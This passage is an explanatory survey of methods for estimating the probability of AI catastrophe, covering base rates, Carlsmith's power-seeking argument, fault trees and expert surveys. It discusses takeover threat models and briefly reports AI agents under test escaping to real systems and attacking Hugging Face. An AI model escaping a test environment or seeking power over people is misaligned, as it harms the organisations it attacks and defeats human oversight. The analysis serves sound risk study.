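A new technology has almost no record of its own, so forecasters have to use the records of comparable things. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) collected several such comparisons for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. The table gives some of his fifty-year figures. His averages give more weight to the comparisons he judged most informative.

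| Reference class | What the figure measures | Weighted average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Existing AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0.07% | 0.10% |
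| Recognised extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.056% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. That range includes the 0.12% that the sceptics gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, and its top is close to the worried group's 20%, although both groups were forecasting a broader event by a later date. A base rate can't settle their disagreement if each side can find a respectable one that supports its view, a problem critics call "reference-class tennis".

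Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. The high extinction estimates in his table come largely from what humans did to other animals, so someone who thinks a machine built by people differs greatly from a rival species has a reason to give a lower estimate.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach entirely. They grant that there is never a single correct reference class, but think extinction by AI is so unlike any past event that no reference class is usable. They say we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or industrial accidents about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

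These reference classes leave out the steps people are least sure about, but they can still be useful. Most of them give figures well below 50%, so anyone who considers extinction nearly certain needs a strong argument about AI in particular and can't rely on the general record of new and frightening things. That record doesn't show that extinction is impossible either, because a few decades without a disaster are too short to establish that.

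### Records kept by survivors

Nobody could find human extinction in the historical record, because there would be no one left to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that survivors therefore underestimate how likely the most destructive kinds of event are. In their example, a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a certain period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption, and people survive in 50 of the 500 that do. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited worlds, or 9%, therefore have an eruption in their past, and inhabitants who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, people would never find one in their world's past.

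One response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did this in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, using data on when habitable planets form to estimate a limit on how often cosmic disasters happen.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no such detour is needed. He accepts that survivors see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but says their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and that over a long record the two effects cancel out. Suppose the chance of a fatal eruption in each generation is either 50% or 1%, and both seem equally likely at first. Humanity would survive ten generations about 0.1% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. People who find they have survived ten generations should therefore favour the lower rate by about 900 to 1.

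The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as ordinary evidence. Thomas compares two studies of diet. A researcher who recruits people because they are 100 years old learns nothing about the diet from their long lives, but one who picks young people at random and sees all of them reach 100 learns a great deal. Thomas thinks our position is more like the second researcher's, because humanity could have died out and did not. Philosophers who think we could only have found ourselves alive will say it is more like the first's.

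This matters more for volcanoes and asteroids than for AI. Even if Thomas is entirely right, he has shown only that a long record is a reliable guide to dangers that existed throughout it. Humanity's survival through two thousand years without computers is therefore very little evidence of how dangerous computers are.

### When the average of past losses misleads

Records of disasters that people survived can mislead about how much damage to expect. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes an investment with a 98% chance of gaining $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. It loses about $10 on average, but an investor has a better than even chance of 30 gains in a row, after which the investment will look safe. He also cites research on flood plains, where people treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed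 to worry about.

Cyber losses are similar. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in April 2024 that most direct losses were around $0.5 million, but that the risk of losing $2.5 billion or more had grown. In June 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyber attack in history and estimated the damage at $10 billion, which is 20,000 times the usual loss. Anyone who had calculated an average loss a month earlier would have missed the most costly attack.

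Even the cost of NotPetya is uncertain. In a review of 2017, the Council on Foreign Relations quoted total losses of $1.2 billion for the companies that had reported them by then, and expected the real cost to be much higher. Later figures for six of the largest victims totaled about $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion estimate covers losses that nobody has publicly added up.

Statisticians often describe losses like these with a power law. Above some minimum size, the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α means that huge losses are more common. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses. If α is 0.65, losses above $10 million are 10^(−0.65) = 0.22 times as common as losses above $1 million. Because they are also ten times as large, each tenfold range of sizes adds more than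 twice as much to the total as the range below it. The average has no upper limit whenever α is 1 or less. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found this pattern in cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 in nearly every business sector.

The average loss can't really be infinite, because the world has a finite amount to lose. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* also cautions that nobody can be sure any real data come from a distribution with an infinite mean. But if the power law is even roughly right, the expected loss depends mostly on attacks bigger than any so far, and the average of past losses will usually be too low.

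The same pattern can help a forecaster estimate how often large events happen from small ones, which are plentiful. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) proposes that ordinary incidents and catastrophes with many victims follow a single power law, which would allow estimates for losses of $100 billion or more. As a rough illustration, suppose that attacks costing at least $10 billion happen once a decade and that α is 0.65. Attacks costing at least $100 billion would then happen about once every 45 years, a chance of roughly 2% a year. However, the once-a-decade rate is based on NotPetya alone, and an α taken from losses at single companies may not fit an attack that hits thousands of them at once.

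### Counting near misses

When the disaster itself has never happened, a forecaster can count its precursors, the smaller incidents and near misses that might have led to it. The method multiplies two numbers:

rate of catastrophe = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

Estimating from past frequency works well for asteroids, as even Narayanan and Kapoor accept. Astronomers know of thousands of small impacts, and they use the physical relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate the rate of large ones that nobody has seen.

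Nuclear false alarms are harder to use. In November 1979 a training exercise got into the live American warning system and appeared as a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signaled that American missiles had been launched, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the alarm was false. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket led Russia's president to open the case used to order a nuclear strike.

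Four alarms in about 80 years suggest roughly four more by 2100, but the record can't show how often an alarm leads to a launch, because none has. Applying Laplace's rule with alarms as the trials gives a 4/(4 + 4 + 1), or 44%, chance of a launch by 2100, which is close to the 48% from counting 80 years without a nuclear war. Counting alarms adds almost nothing because it still relies on the absence of any launch. If a study of the procedures showed that each alarm had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a launch, the estimate would fall to about 0.4%. The useful evidence is therefore in the details of each case, such as how many independent checks remained when someone caught the mistake. In 1979 American officers could compare the warning with data from other sensors, while in 1983 a great deal depended on Petrov's judgement.

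In several cases in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents under test reached real systems outside the test. These cases are better evidence of danger than a laboratory demonstration because the agents broke into organisations that had not agreed to take part.

The known escapes don't provide a base rate for catastrophe. Even to estimate how often escapes happen, one would need to know how many tests the companies ran and how many escapes nobody noticed. Some of the tests also called for hacking, so agents in ordinary use may attack less often. Even a perfect count would not give the chance that an escape grows into something that kills millions of people, and people stopped all the known escapes long before that point. Freitas-Groff got the 0.07% in the table by extrapolating from earlier AI incidents to the death of everyone on Earth, and he called the fit tenuous and poor.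 No known law relates the size of AI incidents to their frequency, as physical laws do for asteroids, and both the agents and the safeguards change from year to year.

The cases should still change a forecast, and how much depends on what the forecaster already believed. Suppose a sceptic puts the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 999, and decides that escapes like these were three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Her odds become 3 to 999, so her probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Someone who had always assumed that agents would escape has much less reason to change his estimate.

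## Estimating by breaking the catastrophe into steps

When no past event is similar enough to supply a base rate, a forecaster can list the steps that would have to happen before the catastrophe, estimate each one and multiply. The grid attack in the first section was a chain of two steps, a 2% chance that attackers break into the control system and a 50% chance that they then cause the blackout. For three steps, A, B and C, the rule is:

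P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Every probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. For example, grid operators might defeat 90% of all attackers but only half of those who have already got into the control system, who are probably unusually skilful. A forecaster who used the operators' overall failure rate of 10% instead of 50% would underestimate the probability of a blackout by a factor of five.

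### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith applied this method to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. Power helps with almost any goal, so he worried that a system with goals its developers never intended would try to get power and keep it.

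He then identified six premises that would have to be true for this to end in an existential catastrophe by 2070. The table gives his probabilities and the result of raising each by ten points. The last column has the figures a group of superforecasters gave for the same premises in 2023.

| Premise (assuming all those above it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points higher | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
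| People are able to build such systems and can afford to | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
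| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **13%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith gave only 40% to the premise about difficulty because he thought ordinary testing would expose many faults, unless the systems hid them. He also gave 40% to the damage growing into a permanent loss of human power. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but far short of the end of human control, and he expected early disasters to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He was less hopeful about preventing the trillion dollars of damage, since the least careful developers would probably go ahead and put pressure on the others to follow.

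His 5% is a lower limit even for the kind of catastrophe he had in mind, because AI could still take power if some of the six premises were false. He would have added a percentage point or two for that possibility. In May 2022 he reported that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the premises.

Raising the probability of each premise by ten percentage points, which is well within the uncertainty of guesses like these, multiplies the final estimate by two and a half. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

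The chain is still useful because it shows which estimates new evidence should change. Someone who has become certain since 2021 that people will build such systems, and will have strong incentives to, can set the first two premises to 100%. Multiplying Carlsmith's other four figures then gives about 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) grouped its evidence under claims closely related to his premises, so a reader can look for support for one number at a time. The steps can also help a government decide where to act. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. In a chain, a policy that halves the probability of any one step without changing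 the others halves the overall probability.

### What other people gave for the same premises

Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters estimate the probability of Carlsmith's premises. The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would face dangerous systems that were tempting to use, which is what the first three premises describe. Their estimates for those premises multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. But they thought it far less likely that such systems would then end human control. Their estimates imply about a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe once the first three premises hold, while his imply about 1 in 4.

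Their overall estimate was 1%, higher than the 0.2% in the table. Multiplying a group's figures for the separate steps may not give the group's figure for the whole chain. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two steps a 90% chance and another gives each a 10% chance. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But the forecasters' individual estimates for the whole chain are 81% and 1%, which average 41%.

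Carlsmith said he moved only a little towards the superforecasters. He had not found their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

Researchers and philosophers who reviewed the report disagreed much more. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 65%. The philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, mostly because he gave 0.1% to the premise about difficulty and 0.5% to a permanent loss of human power. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, shortened the argument to three premises and gave them 85%, 95% and 95%. These multiply to 77%, which he thought was a bit too low. Breaking the question into steps showed where the reviewers disagreed, but it did not make their estimates agree. Soares expects one AI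 system to gain the ability to kill everyone quite suddenly, perhaps by designing microscopic machines, so he thinks people will have little chance to learn from smaller disasters. Carlsmith expects abilities to improve more gradually, as aeroplanes did after 1903.

### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Kokotajlo and Soares suspected that the method itself pushes the answer down. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

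One part of the objection is that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier steps coming true. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably pictured the Trump of 2015 at every stage, not a candidate who had just beaten expectations several times. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a catastrophe takes four steps, and AI developers are equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step has a 90% chance if they are careless and a 30% chance if they are careful, so each step taken alone has a 60% chance. A forecaster who uses 60% for every step gets 0.6⁴, or 13%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, which is 33%. It is higher because every step that happens is evidence that the developers are careless, so the conditional probabilities should rise from 60% to 75%, 84% and 88%.

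People also avoid extreme numbers. If they give 50% to every step they are unsure of, six steps multiply to 1.6% and ten to 0.1%, so a sceptic can get a lower answer just by splitting the story into more steps. And a chain of steps covers only one route to a disaster that may have others.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, accepts that all these mistakes are possible but defends the method. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that doctors will one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman answers that he did use conditional probabilities, that he could see only one plausible route to revival, and that he had wanted the probability to be high. He adds that businesses often estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying the share who get past each stage of a sale, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

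His example supports the arithmetic more than it supports forecasts about AI, because a business can count how many customers drop out at each stage, but nobody can count how often AI systems have taken over. The evidence against the method is also weak. Of Yudkowsky's two examples, only Silver's forecast has a known outcome, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

Carlsmith raised the same worries about his own report. He replied that some events do require many things to happen, and that an argument with few premises can hide this. An extreme case is the two-premise argument in Svarc's *Defending Alignment* that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. To estimate the probability of the second premise, a reader has to judge most of Carlsmith's steps at once. As a check, Carlsmith cut his argument to three premises, with probabilities of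 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not treat this as strong evidence, because he was by then used to thinking in six steps.

Some of Carlsmith's reviewers thought he should have broken survival into steps instead of catastrophe, because survival may also need many things to go right. If it needs six, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only 26%, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. The two chains of steps can't both be right about the same world. To choose between them, a forecaster can ask what would happen if each step failed. Catastrophe could still happen if Carlsmith's second premise failed, since he concedes that people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. But if nobody could build such systems, this kind of catastrophe could hardly happen.

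### Adding other routes with a fault tree

Engineers use a standard method called a fault tree to include several routes to a disaster. They put the disaster at the top and work downwards, asking at each level what could have caused the event above. If several things must all happen, they multiply the conditional probabilities, as in a chain. If any one of several things would be enough, they calculate the chance that at least one happens.

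In the first section, the analyst estimated a 1% chance of the winter blackout, assuming that attackers could cause it only by breaking into the grid's control system. The analyst now thinks of two other ways they could cause it.

| Route | Chance that attackers manage this within ten years | Chance that it then causes the blackout | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the control system | 2% | 50% | 1% |
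| Hide a digital weapon in a supplier's software update | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Take over millions of home heaters and switch them on together | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them causes the blackout is 0.99 × 0.997 × 0.999, or 98.6%. The chance of a blackout is therefore 1.4%. The analyst's original estimate of 1% was too low because it left out the other routes.

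The analyst got the 2% for the heaters by multiplying a 20% chance that automatic protection fails by a 10% chance that engineers then fail to restore power. But if the attack that defeats the protection also blanks the engineers' screens, the engineers might fail 50% of the time. The heater route would then rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the total from 1.4% to 1.8%. Safeguards that can fail for the same reason offer much less protection than their separate failure rates suggest, which is easy to miss when a tree lists them in separate boxes.

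*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines two routes to an AI catastrophe in one formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that people build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy), and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The AI may be misaligned, with probability p₃. If it is aligned, p₄ is the chance that people cannot correct it. With invented values of 50%, 20%, 50% and 20%, the misaligned route contributes 5% and the aligned route 1%. These can be added because an AI can't be both aligned and misaligned.

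Carlsmith's 5% leaves out cases in which people use AI to do the harm, so it doesn't cover every kind of existential catastrophe from AI. A fuller tree would need more branches. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories, according to who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. They point out that humanity has to prevent all five to survive. If each had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10%.

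*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how adding routes to catastrophe can also push an estimate too high. A forecaster who lists twenty independent routes and gives each 2%, because anything lower feels overconfident, gets a total of 33%. If the right figure for each is 0.5%, the total is under 10%. Small errors in the same direction compound over a long list, whether of steps or of routes.

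### When the argument itself may be wrong

Chains and trees can produce extremely small numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number is only as good as the argument behind it. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. A reader also has to allow for a flaw:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

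Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if it is. The sum is then:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The answer is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it. In their own example, Ord and colleagues assume only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and still get a total probability of just over 1 in a million.

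They think the chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

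The paper's main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the chance of one such disaster at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one. It contained a flaw, the survivorship problem from the previous section, which Tegmark and Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was even lower, under one in a trillion, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody could have known that before someone found it.

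Some claims about the later collider at CERN, near Geneva, were bolder. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. The written study he produced with Steven Giddings gave no probability, but it was more reassuring than the number because a mistake in one of its arguments would not invalidate the others. It argued that microscopic black holes would evaporate, that any that failed to evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that any that survived and lost their charge would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

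One objection is that a flaw might mean the true risk is lower than the report claimed. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly fall, while it can rise a great deal. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. A better objection is that the method seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible way for the pencil to cause a disaster, *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

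That reply still requires the forecaster to estimate the hardest number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. This chance should be tiny for the pencil and larger where people have already described how the disaster could happen. They have done so for AI, which makes Thorstad's 1 in 5 million difficult to adopt as it stands. A reader who thinks there is a 1% chance that Thorstad's reasoning is wrong, and who would put the risk at 5% in that case, should put the overall risk at about 1 in 2,000. The same adjustment would hardly change the superforecasters' 1%. Doubts about the argument are therefore a reason to avoid minute probabilities, but they don't make a small probability large.

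### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In an appendix to the official inquiry's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

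The estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. Engineers at the company that made them put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Managers again said 1 in 100,000.

The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that with a crew aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

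Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers', so the accident favoured the engineers' figure by about 900 to 1. A cautious reader could have moved most of the way towards the engineers' figure before the launch by giving the managers' argument just a 10% chance of being unsound, and assuming a risk of 1 in 50 per flight if it was. That would have produced an estimate of about 1 in 500 per flight.

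The managers had also misread warnings from earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets, though the seals were not designed to erode. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. An engineer would say the bridge had no safety factor, even though it was still standing. On Challenger's last flight, a seal in the right-hand booster failed.

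## Asking experts, and how the question shapes the answer

NASA's engineers and managers gave Feynman estimates of the shuttle's risk that differed by a factor of a thousand. A forecaster who consults only one expert will miss whatever that expert misses, so researchers often ask hundreds of experts the same question and combine the answers. The combined figure depends on who replies, how the researchers word the question and which average they report.

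### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% took part, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the answers of these 2,778 researchers. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so readers can compare the answers across years.

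The organisers worded the question about the worst outcomes in several ways and chose at random which version each person saw. The general version, which set no time limit, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median was also 5% for a version with a time limit of a hundred years. It was 10% for a version that asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome.

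That last result is odd because a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than the general case. The group's answers were inconsistent even though no individual's were, because each person saw only one version of the question. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. If people thought much of the danger lay more than a century away, the hundred-year limit should have lowered their answers. The median didn't change, which suggests that they either expected any catastrophe within a century or paid little attention to the limit.

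Journalists then simplified the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounted how headlines in January 2024 announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the question also covered futures in which everyone survives and humanity permanently loses its power. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% a mean, but it was the median. The mean was more than three times as high because a minority gave very large figures. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported in the journal version of the study that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

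AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

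The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. If 49% of a group say 10% or more and everyone else says 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two more people in every hundred move up to 10%, the median becomes 10%. In 2024, 51% of respondents said 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean, a better guide to how far opinion had moved, changed by about two percentage points.

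The organisers warn that their sample does not represent the whole AI industry. They think it probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to choose its sample. The respondents also answered well over a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so their figures can't show how researchers reacted to the attack.

Wording made a much bigger difference when AI Impacts asked about timing. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Sarma and colleagues note that the gap was more than 69 years in the 2023 survey. Anyone who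 uses these surveys to decide whether a catastrophe could happen by 2050 will get opposite answers depending on which question they choose.

### The objection that worried researchers were more likely to reply

Critics of the 2023 survey suspected that researchers who worry about AI were more willing to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. If unconcerned people had left on seeing the word "extinction", many more would have dropped out.

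Her best evidence comes from people who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole group. The match is a good reply to the charge that campaigners pushed the figure up. It also makes the figure weaker evidence about AI, because these people had discussed the subject a few times at most, and some of them may say 5% about anything that seems unlikely but worrying.

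Grace does not claim the sample was perfectly balanced. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts could check for such differences in response rates because it looked up details of people who had not replied, but it could not look up their opinions.

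Another objection is that people who rarely use probabilities may say 5% when they mean something closer to 0.01%. This could be true of many respondents, but it can't explain the whole result, because the quarter of researchers who gave at least 25% in 2024 can hardly have meant 0.01%.

Grace grants that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but she argues that they still refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Even if every researcher who ignored the 2023 invitation dismissed the danger, about a thousand published researchers still gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

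### The Delphi study of 272 experts

AI Impacts collects each person's first answer. In a Delphi study, people revise their answers after seeing one another's, so they can correct misunderstandings and consider arguments they had missed. The organisers remove the names so that a famous or senior member can't easily sway the rest. The group can still be wrong, because members can also persuade one another of something false.

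Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran three such rounds between September and November 2025. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, government and charities. Almost all had spent at least two years working on AI risk, and 214 completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people contributed to each figure.

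For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity. Each point stood for a 1% chance that the worst harm by September 2030 would be at that level. "Negligible" and "minor" meant no deaths, "substantial" meant up to 99, "severe" meant up to a million and "catastrophic" meant more than a million. Each level also had equivalents in financial loss, damaged infrastructure, lost rights and other kinds of harm.

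Suppose an expert gives 8 points to negligible, 10 to minor, 28 to substantial, 33 to severe and 21 to catastrophic. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5, her average severity is:

0.08 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.28 × 3 + 0.33 × 4 + 0.21 × 5 = 3.49

The individual points are invented, but the results match the real averages for weapons and cyberattacks, a category in which people use AI to write malware, develop other weapons or cause mass harm. The experts gave a 21% chance that this category would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments added no safeguards specific to AI. Their average severity rating was 3.49.

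Risks with similar average severity scores can have very different chances of catastrophe. False or misleading information scored 3.44, almost as high, but its chance of catastrophe was only 12.8%. The average also treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor, although the first could mean millions of extra deaths and the second a few broken bones. Someone who cares mainly about the largest disasters should therefore use the percentages rather than the scores.

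The experts also estimated each risk on the assumption that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks then fell from 21% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues left the efforts vague because they feared that a specific budget would influence the answers. One expert may therefore have pictured better testing inside companies while another pictured an international treaty. The lower estimate shows that the experts thought people could prevent a large part of the danger, but a government can't learn from it how much any particular law would achieve.

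At the end, all the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and surveillance with 22.1%. The order was different for severity. Reckless competition between developers tied for the highest severity score but was not among the top five concerns, while overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity.

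Part of the difference is that only specialists rated each risk's severity, whereas everybody could name any risk as a concern. People may also worry more about a moderate harm they see every day than about a disaster they consider unlikely. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher in the other 97% could still put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10%, so a list of people's top concerns is a poor substitute for asking them for probabilities.

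Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, as they did in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the results for different risks. The experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. But the risks overlap heavily, and a single attack with an AI-designed virus could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and failed governance.

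The format may have raised the figures too. When people spread points over a fixed number of boxes, they tend to put something in every box and to make the shares more equal, which here would mean moving towards 20 points each. The experts' estimates for catastrophe ranged from well under 20% to just over it, so they didn't simply divide the points equally. Still, someone who would have answered "one in a thousand" to a direct question may put 5 points in the last box.

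### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

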